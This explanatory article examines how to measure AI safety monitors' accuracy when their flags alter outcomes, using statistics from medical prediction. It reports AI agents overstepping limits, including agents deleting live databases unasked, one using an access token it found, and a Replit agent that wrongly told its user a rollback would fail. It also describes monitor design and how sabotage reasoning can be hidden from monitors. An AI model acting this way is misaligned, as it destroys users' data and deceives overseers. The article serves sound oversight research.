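# Measuring the Accuracy of AI Safety Monitors When Their Flags Change the Outcome

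## Monitors, flags and the figures used to judge them

An AI safety monitor is a model or rule that scores conversations with an AI system, or the actions of an AI agent, for danger. (An agent is a system that carries out a task largely by itself, running commands and using software tools.) When the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises a flag that triggers an intervention, such as withholding a reply, stopping a command, sending the case to a human reviewer or closing an account. All other cases are cleared and proceed. Developers want to know how often a monitor is right. They can check the record of what happened after each verdict, but the verdicts affect that record. It omits harms that flags averted, and it may also omit harms in cleared cases because nobody had a reason to look for them. Medical statisticians encountered versions of this problem decades before language models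 were monitored, and many of the remedies come from their work.

An incident inside the AI company Anthropic is a simple example of the difficulty. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks the agent's commands so the user doesn't have to approve each one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that during a long session the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. It had also queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, and the log records a flag followed by no harm.

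Almost anyone would say the alarm was right in this case, because an engineer can read the commands and work out what they would have done. Other cases are less clear. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a delete command. Auto mode would block this, since the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If the user did want the shared branches deleted, the block only got in the way of a routine task, but the log entry would look the same as if it had prevented a mistake.

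The number of alarms a monitor raises says little about its accuracy. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions over one period included a denial by the classifier, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. A classifier that blocked commands at random could also reach 10%. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on a gate for tool-using agents, is more careful with its own count. It audits all 1,745 decisions that the gate blocked in runs with six agents on retail, airline and telecom tasks, and warns that the counts alone do not establish prevented harm. Retail had the most blocks, 662, and the paper attributes that lead to over-blocking of tools for returns and exchanges.

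### What a monitor takes in and puts out

A misuse classifier checks users' requests and the model's replies. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage design. First, a small classifier called a probe screens all traffic, using numbers the language model already computes internally as it produces an answer, so the screening adds very little computation. Suspicious exchanges then go to a stronger classifier that reads the request and reply together, since a reply that looks harmless alone may be plainly harmful as an answer to that request. A high rate of false alarms is acceptable in the first stage because a flag there only escalates the exchange. Anyone who quotes an error rate for such a system therefore has to say whether it counts the probe's flags or those of the whole pipeline.

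The interventions vary in severity. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company, which develops ChatGPT, sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by level of risk. OpenAI may delay a reply while it runs further checks. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, it loses access to the model, usually after seven days. OpenAI can also block an individual user's identifier. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice of an extra check, one of the milder interventions, does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

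An agent monitor checks an agent's actions. For example, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as shell commands and web requests, and returns a decision to block or allow. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from the input so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs because they might contain hostile instructions. File reads and edits inside the user's project skip the classifier, so its false positive rate depends on whether the evaluator counts those actions. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. Auto mode brings in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

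Auto mode acts before the command runs. The system in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* reviews the agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, while the agent works, and can stop the conversation when something looks wrong. By then the action may be complete, and stopping does not undo it. This is a drawback for safety but somewhat helpful for measurement, because a late review leaves at least the first action and its results to inspect, while a block in advance leaves no evidence of what the command would have done. What the agent would have done after the first action remains unknown. For some kinds of request, OpenAI's system alerts the customer without automatically stopping anything, which preserves more of the evidence if the customer does not step in. OpenAI also cautions that a flag means only that the actions need review, and that its alerts are not a complete audit history.

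### A worked example

Evaluators most need to know which cases would have ended in harm without intervention. Real logs don't record this, so it helps to start with an invented example where the answer is known. Suppose that 100,000 cases, such as conversations or agent actions, pass through a monitor, and that 1,000 of them would end in harm if nobody intervened. The monitor flags 2,000 cases, 800 of them harmful, and clears 98,000, of which 200 are harmful. Intervention prevents 90% of the harm in the flagged cases.

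| | Harmful if left alone | Harmless if left alone | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Cleared | 200 | 97,800 | 98,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, which here is 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the miss rate, also called the false negative rate. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Here it is 800 of 2,000, or 40%, so the other 60% of flagged cases are harmless.

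The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, 1,200 of 99,000, or about 1.2%. It is easily confused with the 60% of flags that are wrong, which counts the same 1,200 cases but divides them by the number of flags. Users with innocent requests care about the false positive rate, while the manager of the review team cares about the share of flags that are wrong.

The last figure is the negative predictive value, the share of cleared cases that are harmless. Here it is 97,800 of 98,000, or about 99.8%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because harm is rare in the example and a monitor that cleared everything would still score 99.0%. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a worse guide. The monitor gets 98,600 cases right, or 98.6%, which is below the 99.0% that a monitor would get by never flagging anything.

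Precision also depends heavily on how common harm is. If only 100 of the 100,000 cases were harmful, and the sensitivity and false positive rate stayed the same, the monitor would raise 80 correct flags and about 1,211 false ones. Precision would fall from 40% to about 6%. Sensitivity and the false positive rate carry over better from one deployment to another, but only if the harmful cases are similar in both deployments and so are the harmless ones.

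Published evaluations often report both a false negative rate and a false positive rate. For the full auto mode pipeline, Anthropic reports a false negative rate of 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The fast first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but had a false positive rate of 8.5%. The slower second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the 17% is a rough figure, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test could not include oversteps that nobody noticed.

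These two rates also do not determine the precision, which is the share of blocks that are correct. If one action in a hundred were dangerous, about 68% of blocks would be correct. If one in a thousand were dangerous, about 17% would be. To tell which figure is nearer the truth, an evaluator has to find out how common dangerous actions were to begin with, and the monitor's interventions obscure that.

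### The outcome that nobody sees

The difficulty comes from the words "if left alone" in the table's column headings. Statisticians express this idea with potential outcomes, a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 for randomised experiments and Donald Rubin later extended to data from outside experiments. Each case has two potential outcomes. Y(0), the untreated outcome, is what would happen without an intervention, and Y(1) is what would happen with one. Each equals 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. If A is 1 when the intervention takes place and 0 when it does not, the observed outcome is Y(A) and the other remains hypothetical.

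*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) applies this notation to a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will return within 30 days of discharge. The intervention is a follow-up appointment after five days. Each patient either gets the appointment or doesn't, and collecting more data cannot show how the same patient would have fared otherwise. Comparing similar patients can sometimes solve this problem, depending on how similar they really are.

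For the blocked deletions on Anthropic's cluster, Y(1) is 0, and an engineer can be fairly confident that Y(0) was 1. For the branches, Y(1) is also 0, but Y(0) depends on what the user intended. In the worked example, intervention averts the harm in 720 of the 800 flagged harmful cases (the prevented outcomes) and fails in the other 80. The 1,200 flagged harmless cases also end without harm, assuming that the intervention itself does no damage. The log therefore has 1,920 entries with a flag and no harm, and nobody can tell the 720 successes from the 1,200 false alarms from the outcome alone. In the cleared cases, the untreated outcome does occur, but people may not find out about it.

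A flag can disturb the monitor's own score in three ways:

- It changes the outcome: the intervention averts the harm that the monitor predicted, and a correct flag then looks like a false alarm.
- It decides which cases people check: reviewers open flagged cases and seldom open cleared ones, so many misses go uncounted.
- It changes later behaviour: users, attackers and AI models adapt to the blocks, and next month's cases no longer resemble the ones on which someone measured the monitor.

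The first tends to make a monitor look worse than it is, and the second better. Both can affect the same log, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Earlier forms of the problem

Doctors encountered the checking problem first. They measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of a definitive examination, such as a biopsy. Because biopsies are invasive, doctors tend to reserve them for patients who test positive. A researcher who counts only the patients who had a biopsy will therefore leave out many people who had the disease but tested negative. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed this problem in 1983 as verification bias; an older name, work-up bias, dates from 1978.

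*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, named a related problem in machine learning. In its main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, so the data for testing a predictive model come from people judges had already chosen to release. The core difficulty, according to D'Amour (2025) in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that evaluators must rely on data collected under the decision system they hope to improve.

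A patient who skipped the biopsy either has a tumour or does not, and a doctor could still check. The detained defendant never had the chance to miss the court date, so there is no outcome to check. The same difference applies to AI monitors. More auditing can help when a misuse classifier has cleared a conversation, because the conversation can still be examined, as the patient can. It helps much less when an agent monitor has blocked a command, because the command never ran and, as with the defendant, there is no outcome to find.

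In 2019 Matthew Lenert and colleagues warned that prognostic models in medicine could become victims of their own success. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis over the next six hours. Clinicians respond to a high score by giving fluids and hydrocortisone. The blood pressure holds, so at the next evaluation the model appears to have overestimated the risk. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) notes that the more adverse outcomes a model helps to prevent, the lower its performance will appear. A forecast can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that gives some transplant patients with lung failure less than a 10%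 chance of survival. Because of that estimate, their doctors withhold a form of life support, more of the patients die, and the deaths seem to confirm the forecast.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the most general treatment of such loops, calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. It treats the data a deployed model will receive as a function of that model. One of its examples is a bank that charges a risky borrower more interest and so makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" is itself the act of apologising. This survey also includes a case closer to a safety monitor, in which school districts predict which pupils will fail to graduate and then spend money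 on helping them, in the hope that the predictions will turn out false.

Feng and colleagues regard verification bias as perhaps the earliest described form of performativity. Statisticians usually treat it as a missing-data problem, while researchers who study predictions that change outcomes tend to use causal inference. The methods overlap a good deal, because the outcome a blocked case would have had without the block is also a missing value.

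## What accuracy means once a flag leads to action

An evaluator has to decide what the monitor's flag was meant to predict before filling in a missing outcome. A flag could mean that the case breaks a rule, for example because a user has asked for something the policy forbids or an agent has done something its user never authorised. Whether a rule has been broken is already settled when the monitor gives its verdict. A flag could instead mean that harm would follow if nobody intervened, which is a claim about the untreated outcome, Y(0). Or it could mean that intervening would help, which is a claim about the effect of the intervention, Y(0) minus Y(1). This effect is 1 when the intervention averts a harm, 0 when it makes no difference and −1 when it causes a harm.

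People use "accuracy" for all of these, and the figures can differ widely. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 flagged cases in the worked example broke a rule. Then 75% of the flags are correct as reports of rule-breaking, 40% as forecasts of harm, and 36% (the 720 averted harms) as signs that intervening would help.

### A deleted database that had a backup

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a delete command. Nobody had asked for a deletion; the agent chose it as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the older interface the agent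 used carried it out at once and made the backups look unavailable too. Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, and PocketOS got all its data back.

No monitor stopped the command, so the outcome without intervention is on record, but how to classify it depends on what counts as harm. No data was permanently lost, but there was an outage, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports more than 30 hours of disruption. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, cites direct harm to the company and its customers. It also lists significant data loss, which is hard to reconcile with Railway's account of the recovery.

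If a monitor had blocked the command, the log would still show what the user asked for and what the agent tried to do, so the evidence of rule-breaking would be the same. But there would be no outcome to show what harm the command would have done. An engineer estimating its effect would have seen that it deleted the data immediately, with no way to undo it, and would probably have recorded a permanent loss, which would have been wrong.

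The effect also depends on when the monitor acts:

| | If harm means permanent data loss | If harm means an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent break a rule? | Yes | Yes |
| Harm if left alone, Y(0) | 1 or 0? The recovery shows 0 | 1 |
| Effect of a block before the command runs | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of a review that finishes after the deletion | 0 | 0 |

The deletion took nine seconds, so a monitor that reviews actions while the agent works could easily have raised a correct flag too late to prevent it. The entry for blocking the deletion in advance assumes the agent would not have found another way to delete the database.

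A log records only one of the two possible outcomes for each case, so estimating the intervention's effect requires comparable cases with and without it. Blocking a case hides Y(0), its outcome without the intervention, but only blocked cases provide evidence about Y(1), the outcome with it. Comparing flagged cases with cleared ones is not enough, because the monitor flagged them for being different. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) argue in *Actions Have Consequences* that an evaluator has to assign verdicts at random to measure their effect from a difference in outcomes.

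Other incidents also show the difference between rule-breaking and harm. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, against explicit instructions. The agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data. By contrast, Fortune (2026) described a user named Grigorev who had let an agent make and execute changes end to end, and who lost data until Amazon's support staff helped restore it. A monitor that checks for rule-breaking might reasonably have cleared that agent's actions, while one that forecasts harm should have flagged them.

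### Did the user allow it?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that agents should be judged by whether they stay within their instructions. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent does so, but also deletes a few promotional emails. The user has lost nothing important, but she has less reason to trust the agent. Zhang and colleagues regard the deletion as a breach whether or not it causes harm.

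Across 286 tasks, agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all oversteps, and an evaluation that looked only at harm would have scored those runs as safe.

Labels for rule-breaking are useful for comparing two monitors because they do not depend on what either monitor would have blocked. Reviewers can label one set of transcripts and run both monitors on it. The comparison works only if neither monitor's flags determined which transcripts went into the set.

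Reviewers also have to agree on the labels. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) defines an overeager action as one that the prompt does not authorise, "explicitly or implicitly", and that either changes something or reads a sensitive location. In its main example, a user casually asks Claude Code to clean up a folder of five files. It deletes all five, including the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Most people would call that overeager, but the user did ask for a cleanup and the password file had "old" in its name, so the label depends on what "implicitly" covers.

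*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives graders firmer rules. "Go ahead" authorises what the agent has just proposed, from that point on. Approval of similar work earlier in the session does not count, and neither does clearly describing the action afterwards. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, are more lenient about disclosure. They look at each assumption behind an act, for example that only one flight reservation matches the name a user gave. The agent must have seen that the assumption holds, have the user's answer about it, or tell the user about the doubt while the act can still be undone.

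These standards can classify the same action differently, so a flag that is correct under one may be a false alarm under another. In the earlier example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Suppose the agent deletes the shared branches, immediately says that the user may have meant only the local ones, and can undo the deletion for a week. Zhao and colleagues' standard would permit this. A grader who gives no credit for later disclosure would probably call it unauthorised, and auto mode would have blocked it.

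Anthropic had the same difficulty with auto mode. In most of the missed actions it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not specifically authorise a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history.

Zhang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by listing the forbidden actions for each task in advance, but this misses any overstep that is not on the list. Even so, a human and an AI judge disagreed on 3 of 100 runs. In one, the user asked the AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent venues, cities and ticket tiers. The human thought this went too far, while the AI judge treated the extra details as context.

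A 3% disagreement matters little when a fifth of the runs contain an overstep, but it could matter a great deal in the worked example, where only 1% of cases are harmful. If reviewers mislabelled 3% of the 99,000 harmless cases, they would create 2,970 false "harmful" labels, almost three times the 1,000 cases that are harmful. The real error rate should be lower, because ordinary traffic probably has fewer borderline cases than a benchmark built around them, but it would have to be well below 1% for false labels to be much rarer than correct ones.

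Intent is harder to label than authorisation. Some monitors look for misaligned behaviour, where an agent knowingly acts against what its developer or user wants. If an agent writes code with a security hole and its written reasoning includes a plan to exploit the hole, the case is easy to label. Without that reasoning, the same code could be sabotage or an honest mistake. Testers who try to get misaligned behaviour past a monitor will remove the incriminating reasoning first, and even careful human reviewers may then be unable to label the transcripts. It is unclear whether such cases should count as misses. Questions about what an agent did, such as whether a password file left the machine, are easier because a test environment can record the answer.

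*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe from targets that are measurable in principle but hard to measure in practice. Authorisation is usually in the second group, since an evaluator could ask the user, while an agent's intent is closer to the first.

### Harm if left alone

Deployed monitors often check for both rule-breaking and potential harm. Auto mode's classifier considers what the user authorised, but Anthropic also designed it to catch actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. If it allows an unauthorised edit that the user can easily reverse, an evaluator who counts all unauthorised actions will record a miss, but one who counts only harmful actions may not.

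The argument for forecasting Y(0) comes from decisions about whether to intervene at all. Doctors often offer treatment to patients with high risk scores. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) point out in *Treatment Drop-in* that this assumes the score is the patient's risk without treatment. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* gives the example of British guidelines that recommend considering statins for anyone whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 10%. If some patients in the data used to build the score started treatment during follow-up, the score may understate the risk for someone who stays untreated.

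A monitor's threshold must also be applied to p, the chance of harm if nobody intervenes. Suppose a harm is 100 times as bad as a block, and a block prevents 90% of harm. Blocking is then worthwhile when 0.9 × p × 100 is greater than 1, or when p is above about 1.1%. If developers train the monitor on logs in which blocks have already prevented most of the harm, a type of case with a 10% untreated risk would show harm only 1% of the time. The monitor would learn to score such cases at 1% and clear them.

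Feng and colleagues make this precise for their hospital model, which makes two readmission predictions for each patient, one assuming a follow-up appointment and one assuming none. They define standalone precision separately for each action a, as Pr(Y(a) = 1 | the model predicts readmission under a). This is the share of patients with that prediction who would return to hospital if all of them received action a. They define negative predictive value in the same way. In the worked example, 40% of flagged cases would end in harm if all were left alone, but only 4% (80 of 2,000) if all received the intervention.

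The hospital also has to decide what performance is good enough, and Feng and colleagues compare three criteria. The simplest requires average precision and negative predictive value to stay above set levels. This is easy to interpret and uses the same measures that were used to approve the hypothetical model in their case study. But an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 flags in the worked example are on shell commands, and half of those are correct, while the other 500 are on web requests, and only a tenth of those are correct. Overall precision is still 40%.

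A stricter criterion sets a minimum level for each predefined subgroup. This would reveal the problem with web requests if they had been defined as a subgroup. It also lets evaluators give less weight to groups in which almost everyone receives the same treatment, because there is little data on the alternative. But the hospital needs more data before deployment to set each level, and must correct for running many tests, which makes a real decline harder to detect.

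The strictest criterion is that the model must not be over-confident for any subgroup. For this criterion, Feng and colleagues use predicted probabilities instead of precision. A prediction above 0.5 must not exceed the true risk by more than a chosen tolerance, and a prediction below 0.5 must not fall short of the true risk by more than that tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, a score of 0.9 fails if the true risk is 0.7, and a score of 0.1 fails if the true risk is 0.3.

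This criterion is the most sensitive to changes, and testing it does not require overlap, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each treatment. But it is not a standard performance measure, and a model may fail it because of a very small group or because it was poorly calibrated from the start. The midpoint of 0.5 would also be a poor fit for many safety monitors. A monitor that flags anything scored above 0.011 could score harmless commands at 0.3, flag all of them and still pass. An evaluator would need to move the midpoint to the monitor's threshold.

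### The difference an intervention makes

All three criteria concern outcomes under a fixed action. Feng and colleagues note that a device's overall effect on patients is a different quantity, and that measuring it would require a different kind of randomisation.

Researchers who favour targeting by effect argue that the people at greatest risk are not always the ones an intervention helps most. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) tested this with reminders to students to renew their financial aid applications. The intuitive policy of sending reminders first to the students least likely to apply without one did significantly worse than a policy based on the reminder's estimated effect.

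The same could happen with a monitor. Suppose each user in one flagged group has a 60% chance of causing harm, but a ban prevents only a tenth of that harm because most banned users open new accounts. Each user in another group has a 20% chance, and a ban prevents 90% of the harm. A hundred bans would prevent 6 harms in the first group and 18 in the second. If a ban prevented the same share of harm in both groups, ranking by risk would give the same order as ranking by effect.

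Effects are difficult to estimate, though. Good estimates may need a lot of data from randomly giving and withholding the intervention, which can be expensive. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) argues that predictions of outcomes can guide interventions better than estimates of effects, for example when the effects are very small and the outcomes are informative about them. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) acknowledges the estimation problem, but finds in simulations with a more accurate effect estimator that targeting by effect produces better results unless policymakers have an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people regardless of benefit. A developer may not need precise estimates, because for a yes-or-no decision it is often enough to know whether the effect exceeds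 a threshold (*Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models*, 2024).

Withholding an intervention is especially risky for a safety monitor because it lets suspected harm proceed. For everyday decisions about which cases to flag, a forecast of Y(0) and a rough estimate of how often the intervention works may be a reasonable substitute for case-by-case effects. The forecast alone cannot justify deployment, because a monitor can predict harm perfectly and still act too late to prevent any. A developer who claims a monitor makes a product safer needs evidence of its total effect across all cases. Sensitivity and precision alone cannot provide that evidence. In the worked example, calculating the 720 averted harms also requires knowing how often the intervention works.

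## Why a monitor that prevents harm looks inaccurate

In the worked example, only 80 flagged cases end in harm, because the intervention averts the other 720 harms. An evaluator who scores the monitor against the log will calculate its precision as 80 of 2,000, or 4%, instead of 40%. Sensitivity also appears too low. The log contains only the 80 harms that happened despite a flag and the 200 that the monitor missed, so sensitivity appears to be 80 of 280, or about 29%, instead of 80%.

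The same arithmetic works for any monitor. If s is the true sensitivity and e is the share of harms in flagged cases that the intervention prevents, then:

- observed precision = true precision × (1 − e)
- observed sensitivity = s(1 − e) / [s(1 − e) + (1 − s)]

In the sensitivity formula, s(1 − e) is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags but that still end in harm, and 1 − s is the share it misses. Both formulas assume that the intervention never causes harm itself, and the sensitivity formula also assumes that every harm in a cleared case is discovered.

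| Share of flagged harm prevented (e) | Observed precision | Observed sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 40% | 80% |
| 50% | 20% | 67% |
| 90% | 4% | 29% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor is the same in every row. A developer who replaced a warning that prevented half the harm with a block that prevented 99% would see sensitivity fall from 67% to 4%, and might conclude that the monitor had broken. The developer would see little sign of the problem in the false positive rate, which rises only from 1.2% to 1.9% at 90% prevention because the 720 averted harms are few compared with the 99,000 harmless cases.

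Ansari and colleagues measured the effect on a published hospital model that uses patients' health records. For patients whom the model flagged but nobody had treated, they simulated treatments that prevented some of the bad outcomes, then re-evaluated the model. Its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24 as the simulated treatments became more frequent and more effective, although the model had not changed. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the bad outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC can fall below 0.5 because treatment prevents bad outcomes among patients with high scores. Most of the remaining bad outcomes are then among patients with low scores, so the model appears to rank patients backwards.

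### A worse monitor can look better

The bias can mislead a developer who compares the current monitor with a possible replacement. Suppose the replacement also flags 2,000 cases, but only 500 of them are harmful: 400 that the current monitor also flags and 100 that it misses. The replacement's true sensitivity is 50%, compared with 80% for the current monitor. In last month's log, the current monitor flagged 80 of the 280 recorded harms, so its measured sensitivity is 29%. The replacement would have flagged about 140 of them, the 100 that the current monitor missed and about 40 of the 80 that happened despite a flag, so its measured sensitivity is about 50%. Its measured precision is also higher, at 7% compared with 4%, although its true precision is 25% and the current monitor's is 40%.

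Hospitals face this problem when they test machine-learning warning systems against older ones. Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London in *The early warning paradox* to compare how well haemoglobin and age each predicted death within 24 hours. Low haemoglobin, or anaemia, can be a sign of serious bleeding, which doctors can treat, but haemoglobin predicted death no better than chance. Age, which nobody can treat, was a far stronger predictor. Ellis and colleagues ask whether a doctor called to see an anaemic patient should instead review the oldest patient on the ward.

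Their explanation is that staff respond to the anaemia, some patients who would have died survive, and the data then show a warning sign followed by no death. They add that an ideal warning system would show a negative association with death, because it would pick out only patients whom staff could still save. The comparison was deliberately simple and does not prove this explanation, because it has no untreated patients to show how well haemoglobin would otherwise have predicted death. Much anaemia is also mild and long-standing, so one reading might be a weak predictor over 24 hours even without treatment. A safety team could misjudge a useful rule in the same way. If a rule always blocks commands that would wipe a live database, the log will never show such a command doing harm, so a developer who removed the rules with the fewest confirmed harms would remove that one early.

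Since success can lower measured accuracy, a drop might mean that the monitor is helping. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows when this is true in a simple mathematical model with two kinds of patient, a treatment threshold and a constant mix of patients. If nobody received treatment before deployment and high-risk patients receive it afterwards, a fall in AUROC means that deployment helped and a rise means that it did harm. If everybody received treatment before deployment and low-risk patients now go without, the reverse is true.

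Some users of Claude Code's auto mode had previously approved each command by hand, which is close to treating everybody, while others had switched the prompts off. A developer would need to know which group a change in AUROC came from before interpreting it. Even then the change would be ambiguous, because in practice the mix of cases also changes and a monitor can actually get worse.

Calibration, the match between predicted risk and how often harm occurs, has the same drawback when used to test a deployed model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it, it has not changed any outcomes. In the worked example, a monitor might correctly give the flagged cases an average risk of 40%. If 40% of them still ended in harm after launch, the monitor would look perfectly calibrated even though the intervention had prevented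 no harm.

### Recovering the true rates

Ansari and colleagues derive formulas that remove the bias. They need three quantities: q, the share of all cases that would end in harm without the monitor; a, the share that the monitor flags; and m, the share that it clears and that end in harm. Every harmful case is either flagged or cleared, so the share that is both flagged and harmful must be q − m. It follows that:

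- precision = (q − m) / a
- sensitivity = (q − m) / q = 1 − m/q

In the worked example, q is 1%, a is 2% and m is 0.2%. Precision is 0.8 / 2, or 40%, and sensitivity is 1 − 0.2 / 1, or 80%. Both match the true values. Neither formula uses the outcomes of flagged cases, so the number of harms the intervention averted does not affect the results. An evaluator can repeat the calculation at different thresholds to rebuild the AUROC curve. But at very high thresholds the monitor flags few cases, and precision becomes unreliable because the formula divides by a very small a.

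The negative predictive value, the share of cleared cases that are harmless, needs no correction. A cleared case proceeds as it would have without the monitor, so its observed outcome is its untreated outcome. In the worked example, the negative predictive value stays at about 99.8% however well the intervention works.

This assumes that the monitor affects events only through its flags. Ansari and colleagues warn that the assumption can fail in a hospital where clinicians see the model's predictions in other ways. A monitor could also affect events when it doesn't flag anything. If a user who once read every command stops reading them because auto mode is on, a cleared command may do harm that the user would have caught. The harm rate among cleared cases is then higher than it was before the monitor was introduced.

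Of the three quantities, a is simple to count, while measuring m requires finding the harms in cleared cases. The quantity q is the hardest to obtain because nobody can observe it once the monitor is running.

### Where the underlying harm rate comes from

A developer can estimate q from the period before launch. Ansari and colleagues point out that this works only if nothing except the monitor has changed since then, an untestable assumption that is often false.

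The formula can give large errors when the amount of harmful traffic changes after launch. Suppose q was 1% before launch, and harmful traffic then doubles while the monitor's true sensitivity stays at 80%. The monitor now misses 400 harmful cases in 100,000, so m is 0.4%, and the formula gives a sensitivity of 60%. If harmful traffic halves instead, the formula gives 90%. If it grows fivefold, m equals q and the formula gives zero. A developer who saw any of these figures might retune a monitor whose sensitivity had not changed.

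Auto mode's traffic changed in this way when it went from an option to the default on several Claude Code plans. Its classifier now checks commands from many people who never chose to turn it on, and a harm rate measured among volunteers may not apply to them. A rate from before auto mode has a different problem, because users who approved commands by hand were already stopping some. Anthropic reports that they accepted 93% of the prompts. The other 7% presumably included some harmful commands, so the earlier rate understates how much harm there would be with no check at all.

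The other way to find q is to start with the harm that still occurs and add back the harm that interventions averted. The simplest version uses e. In the worked example, 80 flagged cases ended in harm and the intervention prevents 90% of harm, so 80 / 0.1, or 800, flagged cases would have ended in harm without it. Small errors in e change the result substantially. If the developer believed that the intervention prevented 95% of harm, the estimate would be 1,600 cases and a precision of 80%, while at 85% it would be 533 cases and 27%. If a block prevents all harm, the calculation is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

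Ansari and colleagues avoid this division by using the intervention's average effect on the cases that receive it. In the worked example, the intervention prevents 720 harms among the 2,000 cases that receive it, an average effect of 36 percentage points. Those cases are 2% of the total, so the intervention lowers the overall harm rate by 0.72 points. Adding this to the 0.28% of cases that still end in harm gives a q of 1%. If some cases already received the intervention before launch, the evaluator subtracts the effect it had then.

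An error in the estimated effect of the intervention changes the precision estimate in proportion to the number of extra interventions per flag. If the monitor starts a new intervention and every flag triggers it, precision is off by the full error, so an estimated effect of 30 points instead of 36 would give a precision of 34% instead of 40%. Ansari and colleagues contrast this with a full intensive care unit. There a model can change which patients get a bed but not how many, so an error in the effect hardly matters, provided it is the same before and after launch.

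If a block always works, its average effect on flagged cases is the share that would otherwise have ended in harm, which is the monitor's precision. This method is then circular, because it requires the number it is meant to estimate. Evaluators have to get that number from a source other than the log of blocked cases.

Hospitals usually try to estimate a treatment's effect by comparing treated and untreated patients. But doctors treat patients because they are ill, so treatment can look harmful. According to *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), models built for prediction commonly estimate the effect of blood pressure drugs in the wrong direction. Ellis and colleagues expect a similar problem if researchers add blood transfusions to their haemoglobin comparison. A safety team that sent only its most alarming cases to human reviewers could likewise find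 more harm among the reviewed cases than the rest, even if the reviewers prevented a lot of harm.

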